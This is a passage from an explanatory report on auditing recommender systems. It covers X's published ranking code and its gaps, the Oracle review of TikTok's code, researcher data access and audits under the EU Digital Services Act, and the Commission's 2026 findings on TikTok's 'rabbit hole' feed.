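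At this point the code should multiply the probabilities by their weights. It has 30 settings for weights, and X published all of them as 0.0, so every post would score zero whatever Navi predicted. The auditor can still learn from the range that the code allows for each weight. For example, the weight for a report can't be above zero, so X cannot use it to reward a post for being reported. But 22 of the 30 weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000.

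The code then lowers the post's score because it is a reply and comes from outside Marta's network, but the auditor can't calculate what the score was before. Four further filters remove the reply if X has switched them on and Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If the reply isn't removed, the code combines it with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, in fixed positions. One module, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing altogether.

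An auditor could therefore prove that the code would have rejected the reply for its age, but could not explain why it came fourth in Marta's feed rather than fortieth.

### What the dead-ends hide

The audit found 13 dead ends in code that the For You pipeline reaches. Three are in tier II, six in tier III and four in tier IV. They include Navi, the production weights, the settings that turn components on or off, the evergreen table and everything that would explain Grok's labels.

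The paid checkmark shows how a rule that was once readable in the code can become hidden in a model. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer has those multipliers, but Navi still receives the checkmark as an input. Depending on how Navi learned to use it, the advantage may have ended, shrunk or even grown. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of closely matched posts with the checkmark turned on and off.

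The code does not define Grok's labels "spam", "low quality" and "slop". Language models can have political and social biases, so the labels could disadvantage some speakers, and outsiders could not check. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer point to files, apparently exported from Meta's AI agent Muse and posted online, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

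Even with Grok's instructions, an auditor might not reproduce its labels, since a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. X stores each post's labels and reuses them, so an auditor who wants to know why a post disappeared needs the stored labels.

Grok also labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that uses it for ranking. But if X turns on a logging setting, the system records how many posts with each label it served to each identified user. Outsiders can't tell whether X has turned on this setting, or whether its advertising systems use the records.

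Some apparent dead-ends were left over from older code. X rebuilt For You around a new pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the published code. The old files refer to 36 settings that the published code no longer defines, including settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. All 36 have definitions in the July 2023 version, and nothing in the 2025 For You pipeline uses the files that refer to them. An auditor who skipped the third step might have wrongly announced that X was hiding its rules for suppressing competitors.

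### What would close the gaps

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four kinds of material:

- for each language-model component, its instructions, its training objectives and its performance on each label
- the values that X uses in production, including those it gives to different experiment groups
- a list of the pipelines that actually run, with unused code removed or marked
- new versions of the code that keep pace with changes to the live system.

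The production values would resolve the most questions for the least effort, because they would turn tier II components into tier I components and show which of the published mechanisms are switched on. But none of the four items would supply Navi. An overseer could manage without a copy, since nobody can tell from millions of parameters whether the model favours paying accounts. It would be more useful for X to run the model on test cases chosen by the auditor, such as the pairs of posts with and without a checkmark.

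Even a complete set of files would show only what X could run. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary on the 2023 release, found no sign that the published parts were fake, but this falls well short of proving that they match the live system. To check that they match, an overseer could pick past requests at random and have X rerun them with the published code and the saved model and inputs. If the resulting posts differ from those in the logs, either X was running something else or it did not save everything that affected the selection.

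### Running the 2026 model

Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the newer code base, xai-org/x-algorithm, because they had begun before X released it and because X's help pages and transparency materials refer to the older one. Their grades therefore can't be applied to the new code. X at first withheld the weights from the new code too, according to PPC Land (2026), but outsiders can now see them. Nobody has yet published an equally careful audit of the rest of the new code.

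Accounts of the May version give different numbers of actions. X's notes list 15 predictions, the reverse-engineering project *x-algo* counts 19, and the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the file that computes the score. They may be counting different things, but an auditor should take the number from the code rather than from a description of it.

The May release includes a small working version of Phoenix, which has no equivalent in the older code. The download is about 3 GB, and the model has two transformer layers. A single program takes a user's history, retrieves candidate posts and ranks them, following the same order of steps as the live system.

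An auditor can use this model to check how the design behaves. One test could confirm that a diet post gets the same score alone as it does alongside twenty others. In another, the auditor could write two histories that differ only in whether the user lingered on eleven diet posts, then compare the candidates and probabilities the model returns for each. The comparison would show how much those eleven reactions can change this model's output.

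The test would not show how much lingering on the eleven posts changes the production model's predictions, because that model has different parameters and keeps changing. If lingering raised the chance of a reaction to the twelfth post from 5% to 8% in the small model, it might raise it to 15% in the production model or have no effect. A null result would also be inconclusive, because a small model may fail to learn a subtle pattern that a larger one learns. The small model also identifies posts by their numbers and has learned nothing about posts published since X trained it, so its predictions for newer posts are unlikely to be reliable. It also contains no information about how many of X's users have histories like the invented ones.

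The small model is most useful for rehearsing a test. An auditor can write the histories, find mistakes in the test and decide what counts as a large difference without X's help. X can then run the finished test on the production model while the auditor watches.

### Whether the promised updates came

Musk had also promised "comprehensive developer notes" with each four-weekly release, according to PPC Land. Counting from 20 January, seven updates were due by 13 August, but X appears to have delivered two, on 15 May and 13 August. X's notes at the end of May listed only the May update, and *x-algo* still used it at the end of July. Updates seem to have become more frequent after that, judging by the weight changes Mick recorded.

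The gaps make it harder to combine code with other evidence. If researchers had run test accounts on X in March, they would have had only the January code to explain the results, and X might have changed the live system many times in between.

### Oracle and TikTok's two billion lines

X decided for itself what to publish, but TikTok offered a much deeper inspection in the United States, under threat of a ban. The government feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. In August 2022, TikTok proposed that Oracle, an American cloud computing company, hold all the code for the US app on its own servers, inspect it, and review each update before it went live. Oracle would report regularly to the government, and a separate inspector could examine the code.

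The government rejected the proposal, partly because the task was so large. In a declaration for the court case that followed, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had put the code at 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for the Windows operating system. Oracle estimated that reviewing that much code would take three years, even if nobody changed it. At that rate, about 1.8 million lines a day, reviewing X's older code base would take around eight hours. But PhoneArena's *It could take up to three years to review TikTok's source code* reports that the government's lawyer, at a hearing in the case, described TikTok's code as "changed 1,000 times every day".

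In the same court record, Steven Weber, who gave evidence for TikTok, replied that no software company could pass a "perfect review", and that reviewing changes takes far less work than reviewing all the existing code. William Farrell, the security officer of TikTok's US data subsidiary, added that Oracle could start with the riskiest parts, such as the mobile app, leave code written by outsiders until later, and use automated tools on all the code.

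The audit of X supports TikTok on this point, since two researchers found the main gaps in 615,000 lines of code without reading them all. But they were looking for the usual path of a post. A deliberately hidden instruction could be anywhere, including in code that looks too routine to inspect.

The U.S. Department of Justice also objected that the code of even a short program would not show how employees had used it. TikTok employees can manually boost a video with a feature called "heating", and viewers can't tell when they have. An inspector who had read all 2 billion lines of code would know that the feature exists, but not whether an employee had used it to promote a popular singer or to please the Chinese government. The inspector couldn't tell from the feed either, because videos criticising American policy might also spread because they are popular.

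To investigate heating, an overseer would need a record of every boost, with the employee's name, the stated reason and the number of extra views. Employees could lie about their reasons, but the overseer could still check whether boosted videos lean towards one side of a dispute, which reading the code would not show.

The appeals court accepted the government's judgement that the agreement would not have been enough, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture in January 2026. According to the venture's announcement, published by the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture itself will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. It will also continually review the source code, "assisted by" Oracle, which will keep the algorithm in its US cloud.

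Under the 2022 proposal, Oracle was to inspect code that another company had written and hold back updates until it had finished. The announced terms are weaker on this important point, because the venture reviews the code it runs and Oracle's role is vague. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) had already reported criticism that the arrangement repeated TikTok's earlier project with Oracle.

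In a letter to Oracle dated 29 May, US senator Markey (2026) complained that the company had refused to brief his staff. He asked whether Oracle's employees would read any source code, whether anyone had finished reviewing ByteDance's original code, and which models the venture would retrain. He also doubted that a review would catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security update.

Retraining has its own limits. *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity* (Culhane, 2026) reports that ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, and that a lawsuit against the deal claims ByteDance still owns it. Retraining changes a model's parameters but not the rules around it, so a hand-set weight that favours some kind of video will still favour it after retraining. The new training data also record people's reactions to what the old model showed them, so the retrained model may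 keep some of the old one's tendencies.

### The case for secrecy

Companies keep their ranking code private mainly because competitors could copy it and spammers who knew the moderation rules could evade them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that these reasons explain some of the dead ends in X's code, but outsiders can't judge which omissions are justified without seeing what X left out.

The concern about gaming is reasonable, since *x-algo* turned X's May release into a playbook and tools for people who want to reach more users. Still, some details are more dangerous to publish than others. An author who learns that copying a link has a weight of 20 can beg readers to copy links, but this will help only if the model comes to predict that they will. A spammer who learns the exact score at which software flags a post can keep rewording it until it passes. In August, X published its weights but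 withheld the systems that predict rule violations, which fits this distinction. Another platform that wants to keep its weights secret should have to explain why publishing them would do more damage there than on X.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the trained model, which is expensive to produce and which a competitor could use immediately. It is weaker for the weights the platform chooses for ranking posts, because a competitor with a different model and different aims would have to choose its own.

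Neither argument justifies refusing an inspector who is bound to confidentiality, because the inspector is neither a competitor nor a spammer. TikTok was willing to open all its code to Oracle when it would otherwise have lost the American market. Each additional inspector increases the risk of a leak, but a company can reduce that risk by keeping the material on its own machines and letting inspectors run tests there. The DSA already gives regulators and approved researchers ways to obtain unpublished information, and these could be used for such inspections, though the law does not mention source code.

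An overseer could ask for different access to different material:

| Material | Main risk if published | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights, definitions of labels | Authors adapt their posts | Public |
| Spam thresholds, instructions to language models | Spammers evade the rules | Confidential |
| Trained model | Competitors copy it | Tests on the company's machines |
| Logs of selections and stored labels | Users lose their privacy | Confidential, with names removed |
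| Records of manual boosts | Employees face harassment | Confidential, with totals made public |

When an inspection is confidential, the public has to take the inspector's word for the result. Oracle's role at TikTok is an extreme case. Even a senator could not find out what Oracle was inspecting, and Oracle also hosts the systems of the company it is helping to check. Inspectors can keep a company's secrets and still publish the dates and versions they examined, the tests they ran, the questions they could not answer and their business ties to the company.

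## Using legal powers to get evidence

Nobody outside TikTok can count how many sixteen-year-olds got twelve diet videos in a row last month, but the company's own logs may record this. The DSA gives regulators, auditors and researchers different rights to this kind of evidence.

### Who can see what

| DSA article | Evidence | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The recommender's main parameters, and why some matter more than others | Everyone, in the terms and conditions |
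| 34 | The company's assessment of its systemic risks | Regulators in full, the public with confidential parts removed |
| 37 | The yearly report by an independent auditor | Regulators in full, the public with confidential parts removed |
| 40(3) | Explanations of how the recommender works and how staff test it | The Commission and the coordinator in the company's home country |
| 40(4) | Data that the public cannot see | Vetted researchers, for one approved project |
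| 40(12) | Data that anyone can see on the platform, in a form suited to research | Eligible researchers, directly from the company |

An overseer can start with the Article 27 statement because it is free and quick to read. The statement should list the signals that matter most, but the company doesn't have to give numbers. For example, the company can write that watch time counts for more than likes without giving either weight.

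An overseer also should not assume that a platform's explanations are accurate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations, in which TikTok attached the reason "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

The overseer should look for measurements in the risk assessment. A company may write that it limits repetitive recommendations on sensitive subjects without saying which subjects it means, how many videos in a row it allows, or whether teenagers' feeds changed when it introduced the limit.

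Bekavac and Mayer note that Article 40(3) lets regulators require a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. Regulators could ask what the ranking model is rewarded for in training, which results staff use to choose between two versions of the recommender, and how long trials last. The answers would help establish whether the system has an incentive to change its users. They would still be the company's own account, so regulators should also ask for the trial results behind them.

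### What the paid auditors tested

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked three duties in four reports from the first year of DSA audits, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors were two accounting firms: EY, which audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, which audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
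| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it |
| Target no advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Pointed to contracts that assign responsibility for the data | Tested that software blocks forbidden keywords |

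Only some of these checks tested what the system did. Suppose Ines switches off personalisation on Instagram and diet videos fall from 60% of her feed to 58%. An auditor who checked only that the switch was easy to find would see no problem. An auditor using the YouTube method would detect a change, but could still report that the switch influenced the recommendations without measuring by how much.

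The checks on advertising have a similar gap. A company can block the word "depression" as a targeting term and still deliver an advertisement to people whose viewing suggests they are depressed. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine who received the advertisement.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram have nearly identical methods and conclusions. Some overlap is natural because Meta owns both platforms and may use the same controls on each. But the platforms have different users and feeds, and a test of one feed's output is not evidence about the other's.

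All the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods work well for a payment system in which two people must approve every large transfer, because the rule will probably work the same way next month. A recommender may change many times in a month, so findings about it may soon be out of date. KPMG acknowledged that it could not assess all the changes TikTok made to its recommender systems during the year.

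KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such gaps, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on questions about as hard to test. A ranking of the platforms by audit results may therefore reflect how candid their auditors were. It is better to note the evidence behind each conclusion, which might be a policy document, an interview, a look at the settings page or a test of the feed.

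Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Regulators receive the full reports, so they can check whether YouTube's auditors measured the accuracy of its age estimates or relied on what the company told them.

#### Adding simulated users to audits

The researchers propose adding weeks-long tests with simulated users to the ordinary audits. In their example, simulated users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 spend up to an hour a day on a platform for 20 days. The auditor counts the advertisements that match each user's interests. If minors don't get significantly fewer of these advertisements than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

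That rule needs changing before anyone relies on it. With only five accounts in each group, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so a compliant platform could fail because the test was too small. A platform that profiled minors half as often as adults could pass a large test, although the DSA bans the practice entirely. A better test would compare minors with different interests, as Solarova's team did in its own TikTok test.

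Solarova and colleagues accept that simulated users are expensive to build, behave less naturally than people and often produce results that others can't repeat. They also want to keep the ordinary audits, because test accounts can't show whether a company has enough trained staff or keeps its data secure. They propose giving outside researchers a larger role, either as auditors or in checking the auditors' results.

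### Who pays the auditor

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors who write a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and other platforms may avoid hiring them. Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* of "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to legitimise what they are already doing.

The DSA protects against this only in part, because auditors still want to be hired again. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and one firm can audit the same service for at most ten years in a row. The firm also cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after it.

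Auditors have a reasonable case too. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and somebody has to pay for work that requires months of access to a company's staff and systems. KPMG's negative conclusions show that auditors can find against the companies that pay them. The DSA does not define terms such as "reasonable certainty" about a user's age, and the Commission's audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence without setting thresholds. An auditor who invented a strict threshold would probably face a dispute with the client that the law could not settle.

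Solarova and colleagues list several alternatives, including compulsory rotation of audit firms and a publicly funded audit body. Rotation would weaken auditors' incentive to please the platform, but each new firm would have to learn a very complicated system from the beginning. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the platform. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee, so collecting the money would be relatively easy, but legislators would have to change the DSA first.

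### Public data and the fine on X

Under Article 40(12), eligible researchers can get data already visible on a platform, such as public posts and their like counts, by applying directly to the company. This data can't show which teenagers received a video, but researchers could use it to find out how many diet videos creators are posting, or to build a labelled collection for a later study.

Companies have often made it difficult for researchers to get data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access, EUobserver reported. The companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

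The Commission reached its first final decision under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. According to EU Reporter, the decision rested on three grounds:

- the deceptive use of blue checkmarks (Article 25)
- failings in X's advertising repository, the searchable archive of advertisements that very large platforms must keep (Article 39)
- failure to give researchers proper access to public data (Article 40(12)).

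The Commission based the fine on the nature of the infringements, how long they had lasted and how seriously they affected EU users. A company can challenge such a fine in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not by itself suspend the company's duty to give access.

The Commission's reasoning became public on 28 January 2026, when the US House Judiciary Committee published an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe how House Republicans presented it as a secret censorship decision. None of the decision's three grounds required X to remove a post.

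In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's promises to researchers. X will screen applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). X has six months to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then assess them. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission still accepted it, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

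Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the changes will last. He cites a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. X had not given direct access to any applicant in the tracker, and had sent some of them repeated rounds of questions. Researchers who had trouble may be more likely to share their correspondence, so the tracker can't establish X's overall refusal rate. Researchers could check the remedy by submitting new applications and recording how long X takes, how many questions it asks and how much data it provides.

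X must submit the audit report within six months of making the changes, according to *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026). If X uses all the time it has, the report will arrive around July 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened the case.

The Commission's latest steps against Meta and TikTok concern other duties. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its feed, Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). On 30 November it made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. The European Commission says in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that they cover reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation. They do not settle the 2025 finding about researchers. The Brussels Times reports in *EU forces Meta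 to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* that the Commission also closed two parts of the same proceedings that day, while other parts continue.

### Applying for data that only the company holds

Researchers can use Article 40(4) to request the data most relevant to Ines. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which entered into force on 29 October 2025. It lists examples of what they can request, including histories of what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users.

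An application goes through these steps:

1. The researchers define a project on a systemic risk in the EU, or on a measure meant to reduce one. They look at the company's data catalogue, which describes the data it holds. They can also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out. If they could get the data elsewhere, they have to explain why that would not be good enough.
2. They write the application. It must show that each of them belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests, and must disclose the project's funding. It must also describe the data, explain why the project needs that much of it for that period, identify the risks to privacy and security, and commit the team to publishing its results free of charge.
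3. They submit it through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is established. The second makes the decision in either case. For TikTok, this is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator.
4. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for the data. The request sets the dates and conditions of access, such as whether researchers receive the data or have to analyse it on a secure system.
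5. The company can ask the coordinator to amend the request on two grounds. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would create a significant weakness in its security or expose confidential information. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access, but are not an automatic reason to refuse.
6. If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree.
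7. The company provides the data with the documentation needed to understand it, such as definitions and records of changes. It cannot forbid standard analysis software or add its own conditions on personal data.

Researchers can be based outside the EU if they study risks within it. Their approval covers only the project in the application. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) includes the reasoned request in its definition of a vetted researcher, so qualifications alone don't make a professor one.

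The DSA gives the company 15 calendar days to ask for an amendment and the coordinator 15 to answer. Mediation can add five working days for the company to request it, 20 to appoint a mediator and 40 for the talks. With the first 80 working days, the total is 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about eight months without holidays or extensions. A platform could replace its ranking model several times before the researchers see any data, so they should ask for data from a past period and the record of changes made during it.

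### The first applications

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first refusals. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts they could not reliably get through TikTok's research interface, and for unpublished material such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026.

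The application failed on five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members were researchers, partly because it sent documents in a language the Irish regulator could not accept. It also had not said enough about its independence, its data security, why it needed the data and the period covered, or how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They wrote their application like one for a research grant, but an application to the regulator starts a legal procedure under Irish law, and someone could challenge the decision in court. They advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Later applicants have more guidance, but a small charity without a legal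 department would still struggle to meet this standard.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, a law firm still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request. The firm also pointed out that a platform could appeal against such a request under Irish broadcasting law, which would extend the eight months. Coordinators have to publish a summary of every reasoned request on the portal, so anyone can check there for the first approvals.

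Companies and researchers may also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define the word. Companies tend to interpret it as anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. Totals would not reveal a small group of teenagers with unusual feeds, so an application should name each field it needs.

### A request to find out who gets the harmful videos

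Suppose a university team wants to know whether TikTok shows most of its diet videos to a small group of teenagers. Meßmer and Degeling recommend turning a broad risk, such as harm to mental well-being, into a scenario by specifying who is affected, what the harm is, which part of the platform is involved and what might follow. Here the scenario is that the For You feed repeatedly shows diet videos to a minority of users aged 13 to 17, which could make them feel worse about their bodies.

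| Part of the application | What the team could write |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of diet videos goes to the 1% of teenagers who receive the most? |
| Accounts | 100,000 chosen at random from EU users registered as 13 to 17 |
| Data on each account | A random number in place of the name, and an age band |
| Data on each selection | The time, the video, how long the user watched, and whether the user followed its creator |
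| Period | 28 consecutive days |
| Data left out | Names, messages, contacts, exact birth dates and locations |
| Protection | Analysis on a secure system, and no published figure about fewer than 50 people |

The team has to justify its sample size. If one teenager in 1,000 gets a feed dominated by dieting, a sample of 100,000 teenagers' accounts will include about 100 such feeds, but a sample of 1,000 will include only about one. A viewing history may suggest that someone has an eating disorder, so the team should treat it as health data, state the legal basis for using it and assess the risks to the teenagers' privacy.

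At 186 selections a day, the sample would contain about 521 million selections. Suppose 1% of them are diet videos. The table uses invented figures to show two ways TikTok could have distributed them.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Diet videos as a share of all selections | 1% | 1% |
| Share of diet videos that goes to the top 1% of users | 1.4% | 40% |
| Diet videos a day for each user in the top 1% | 2.6 | 74 |
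| Diet videos a day for everyone else | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A company that reported only the first row could truthfully say that diet videos make up 1% of what teenagers see. In the concentrated feed, 1,000 of the 100,000 teenagers get 74 diet videos a day, which is 40% of what the feed selects for them.

The top 1% receive slightly more than 1% of the diet videos even in the evenly spread feed, because some people get more by luck. Luck has a larger effect over short periods, and with a single day of data it alone would give the top 1% about 3.4% of the videos. The team can use this calculation to explain why it needs four weeks of data.

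Labelling errors can also hide this concentration. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the other videos as diet videos, it would produce about as many false labels as there are real diet videos. The false labels would be spread across everyone's feeds, so the top 1% of users would appear to get about 20% of the diet videos instead of 40%. The sample that the team checks by hand should therefore include videos from the most concentrated feeds.

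If the top 1% of users get 40% of the diet videos, that would not prove that the recommender caused the concentration. Some teenagers spend four hours a day on the app and see more of everything, so the team should also rank users by the share of their feed that is about dieting. It should repeat the calculation for a harmless topic such as football. If the top 1% for football also get 40% of the football videos, TikTok probably concentrates every interest like this, although that would not make the diet feeds safer.

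The team could remove some of the effect of users' own choices by leaving out videos from creators they follow. To learn more about the cause, it could also ask for the results of any trial in which TikTok limited repeated videos on one subject for only some users. If the top 1% of users received 40% of the diet videos without the limit and 15% with it, the recommender's design would account for much of the concentration.

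TikTok might reply that it has not kept records of everything it showed each user. The coordinator would then have to decide whether TikTok had justified this claim and whether the data was permanently missing. The team could instead ask for data from a future period, if TikTok can start recording what it shows each user.

The Commission and the Irish regulator can each require TikTok to provide data needed to check its compliance with the DSA, so either could ask for the figures in the second table without waiting for researchers. They should also ask for the method and a sample of the records, since TikTok would be choosing which videos count as diet videos.

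### China and the United States

Since March 2022, China has required any company whose recommender could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its use and the company's own assessment of it. The regulator publishes a list of registered algorithms with short descriptions.

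This gives the Chinese regulator information about a recommender soon after launch, without having to send each company a separate demand. But the rules don't give independent researchers a right to data, as Article 40(4) does, so outsiders can't check the regulator's conclusions. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, and a regulator that wants feeds to favour certain views can't easily reassure users that nobody is manipulating them.

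The United States has no federal law that gives researchers access to platforms' data. Senators proposed one in 2021, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions. It sent such orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published a staff report in September 2024. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, but the parties choose what to ask for, and courts often keep the documents secret. American researchers who want to study Ines's feed may therefore do better to apply in Dublin, if their project concerns risks to people in the EU.

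## Changing the feed and checking that the change works

Suppose a research team gets TikTok's logs and confirms that 1% of teenagers receive 74 diet videos a day. TikTok would still have to change its system, and someone outside the company would have to check that those teenagers then received fewer such videos. In 2026 the European Commission began to demand changes like this from TikTok and Meta, but its findings so far are preliminary.

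### The preliminary findings of 2026

| Date | Service | Design in question | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations depend less on engagement |
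| 6 November | TikTok | How For You responds to what users watch and like | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly |

In February, the European Commission also objected that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, The Journal reported. Erkul Dayanç (2026) describes similar preliminary findings about Meta's tools in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. Meta disputes the allegations, and that case was still open when the company settled a different one on 30 November, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

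The November findings are about the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which relays most of the press release, adds that the system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a sign of interest.

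The EU's investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). An official told Politico that they focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság's summary of the Politico report (*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok*, 2026). The findings therefore don't establish, even provisionally, that the same loop radicalises people politically.

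### What TikTok's risk assessment left out

The Commission's first objection is that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender could create these loops. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that the company's 2025 risk report does discuss "Concentrated Content", meaning videos that break no rule but may harm people who see many of them. However, the report combines this risk with others, such as overlong use and social comparison, and rates them together as medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them, so a reader can't tell how much of either rating comes from repetition.

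TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, software designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola points out that the report does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support the lower rating, the company cites its removal of rule-breaking videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion works on videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removals don't show whether dispersion reduces repetition.

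The second objection is that the safeguards don't work well enough. Officials told reporters that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release, the button is weak because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something.

TikTok rejects the EU's findings. In Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the company claims to give users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". An auditor can test that claim by using its controls and measuring how the feed changes.

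### How strong the evidence is

The Commission reviewed TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to its questions. It also read the scientific literature and interviewed experts in recommender systems, psychology and psychiatry. According to Martin, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and spent two and a half years building their testing tools. One official said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

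The officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and challenge it, but the public can't yet judge the size of the problem because the announcement omits how many similar videos an account received and how much that number fell after someone pressed "not interested". The Commission could publish these results in a final decision without revealing how to recognise a test account.

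TikTok may hold better evidence about dispersion than anyone outside the company. Martin mentions an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing the group's feeds with other users' feeds would show how far the changes reduced repetition. The Commission could ask for that comparison, and should also ask how long TikTok kept teenagers in the control group after it had reason to think the changes helped.

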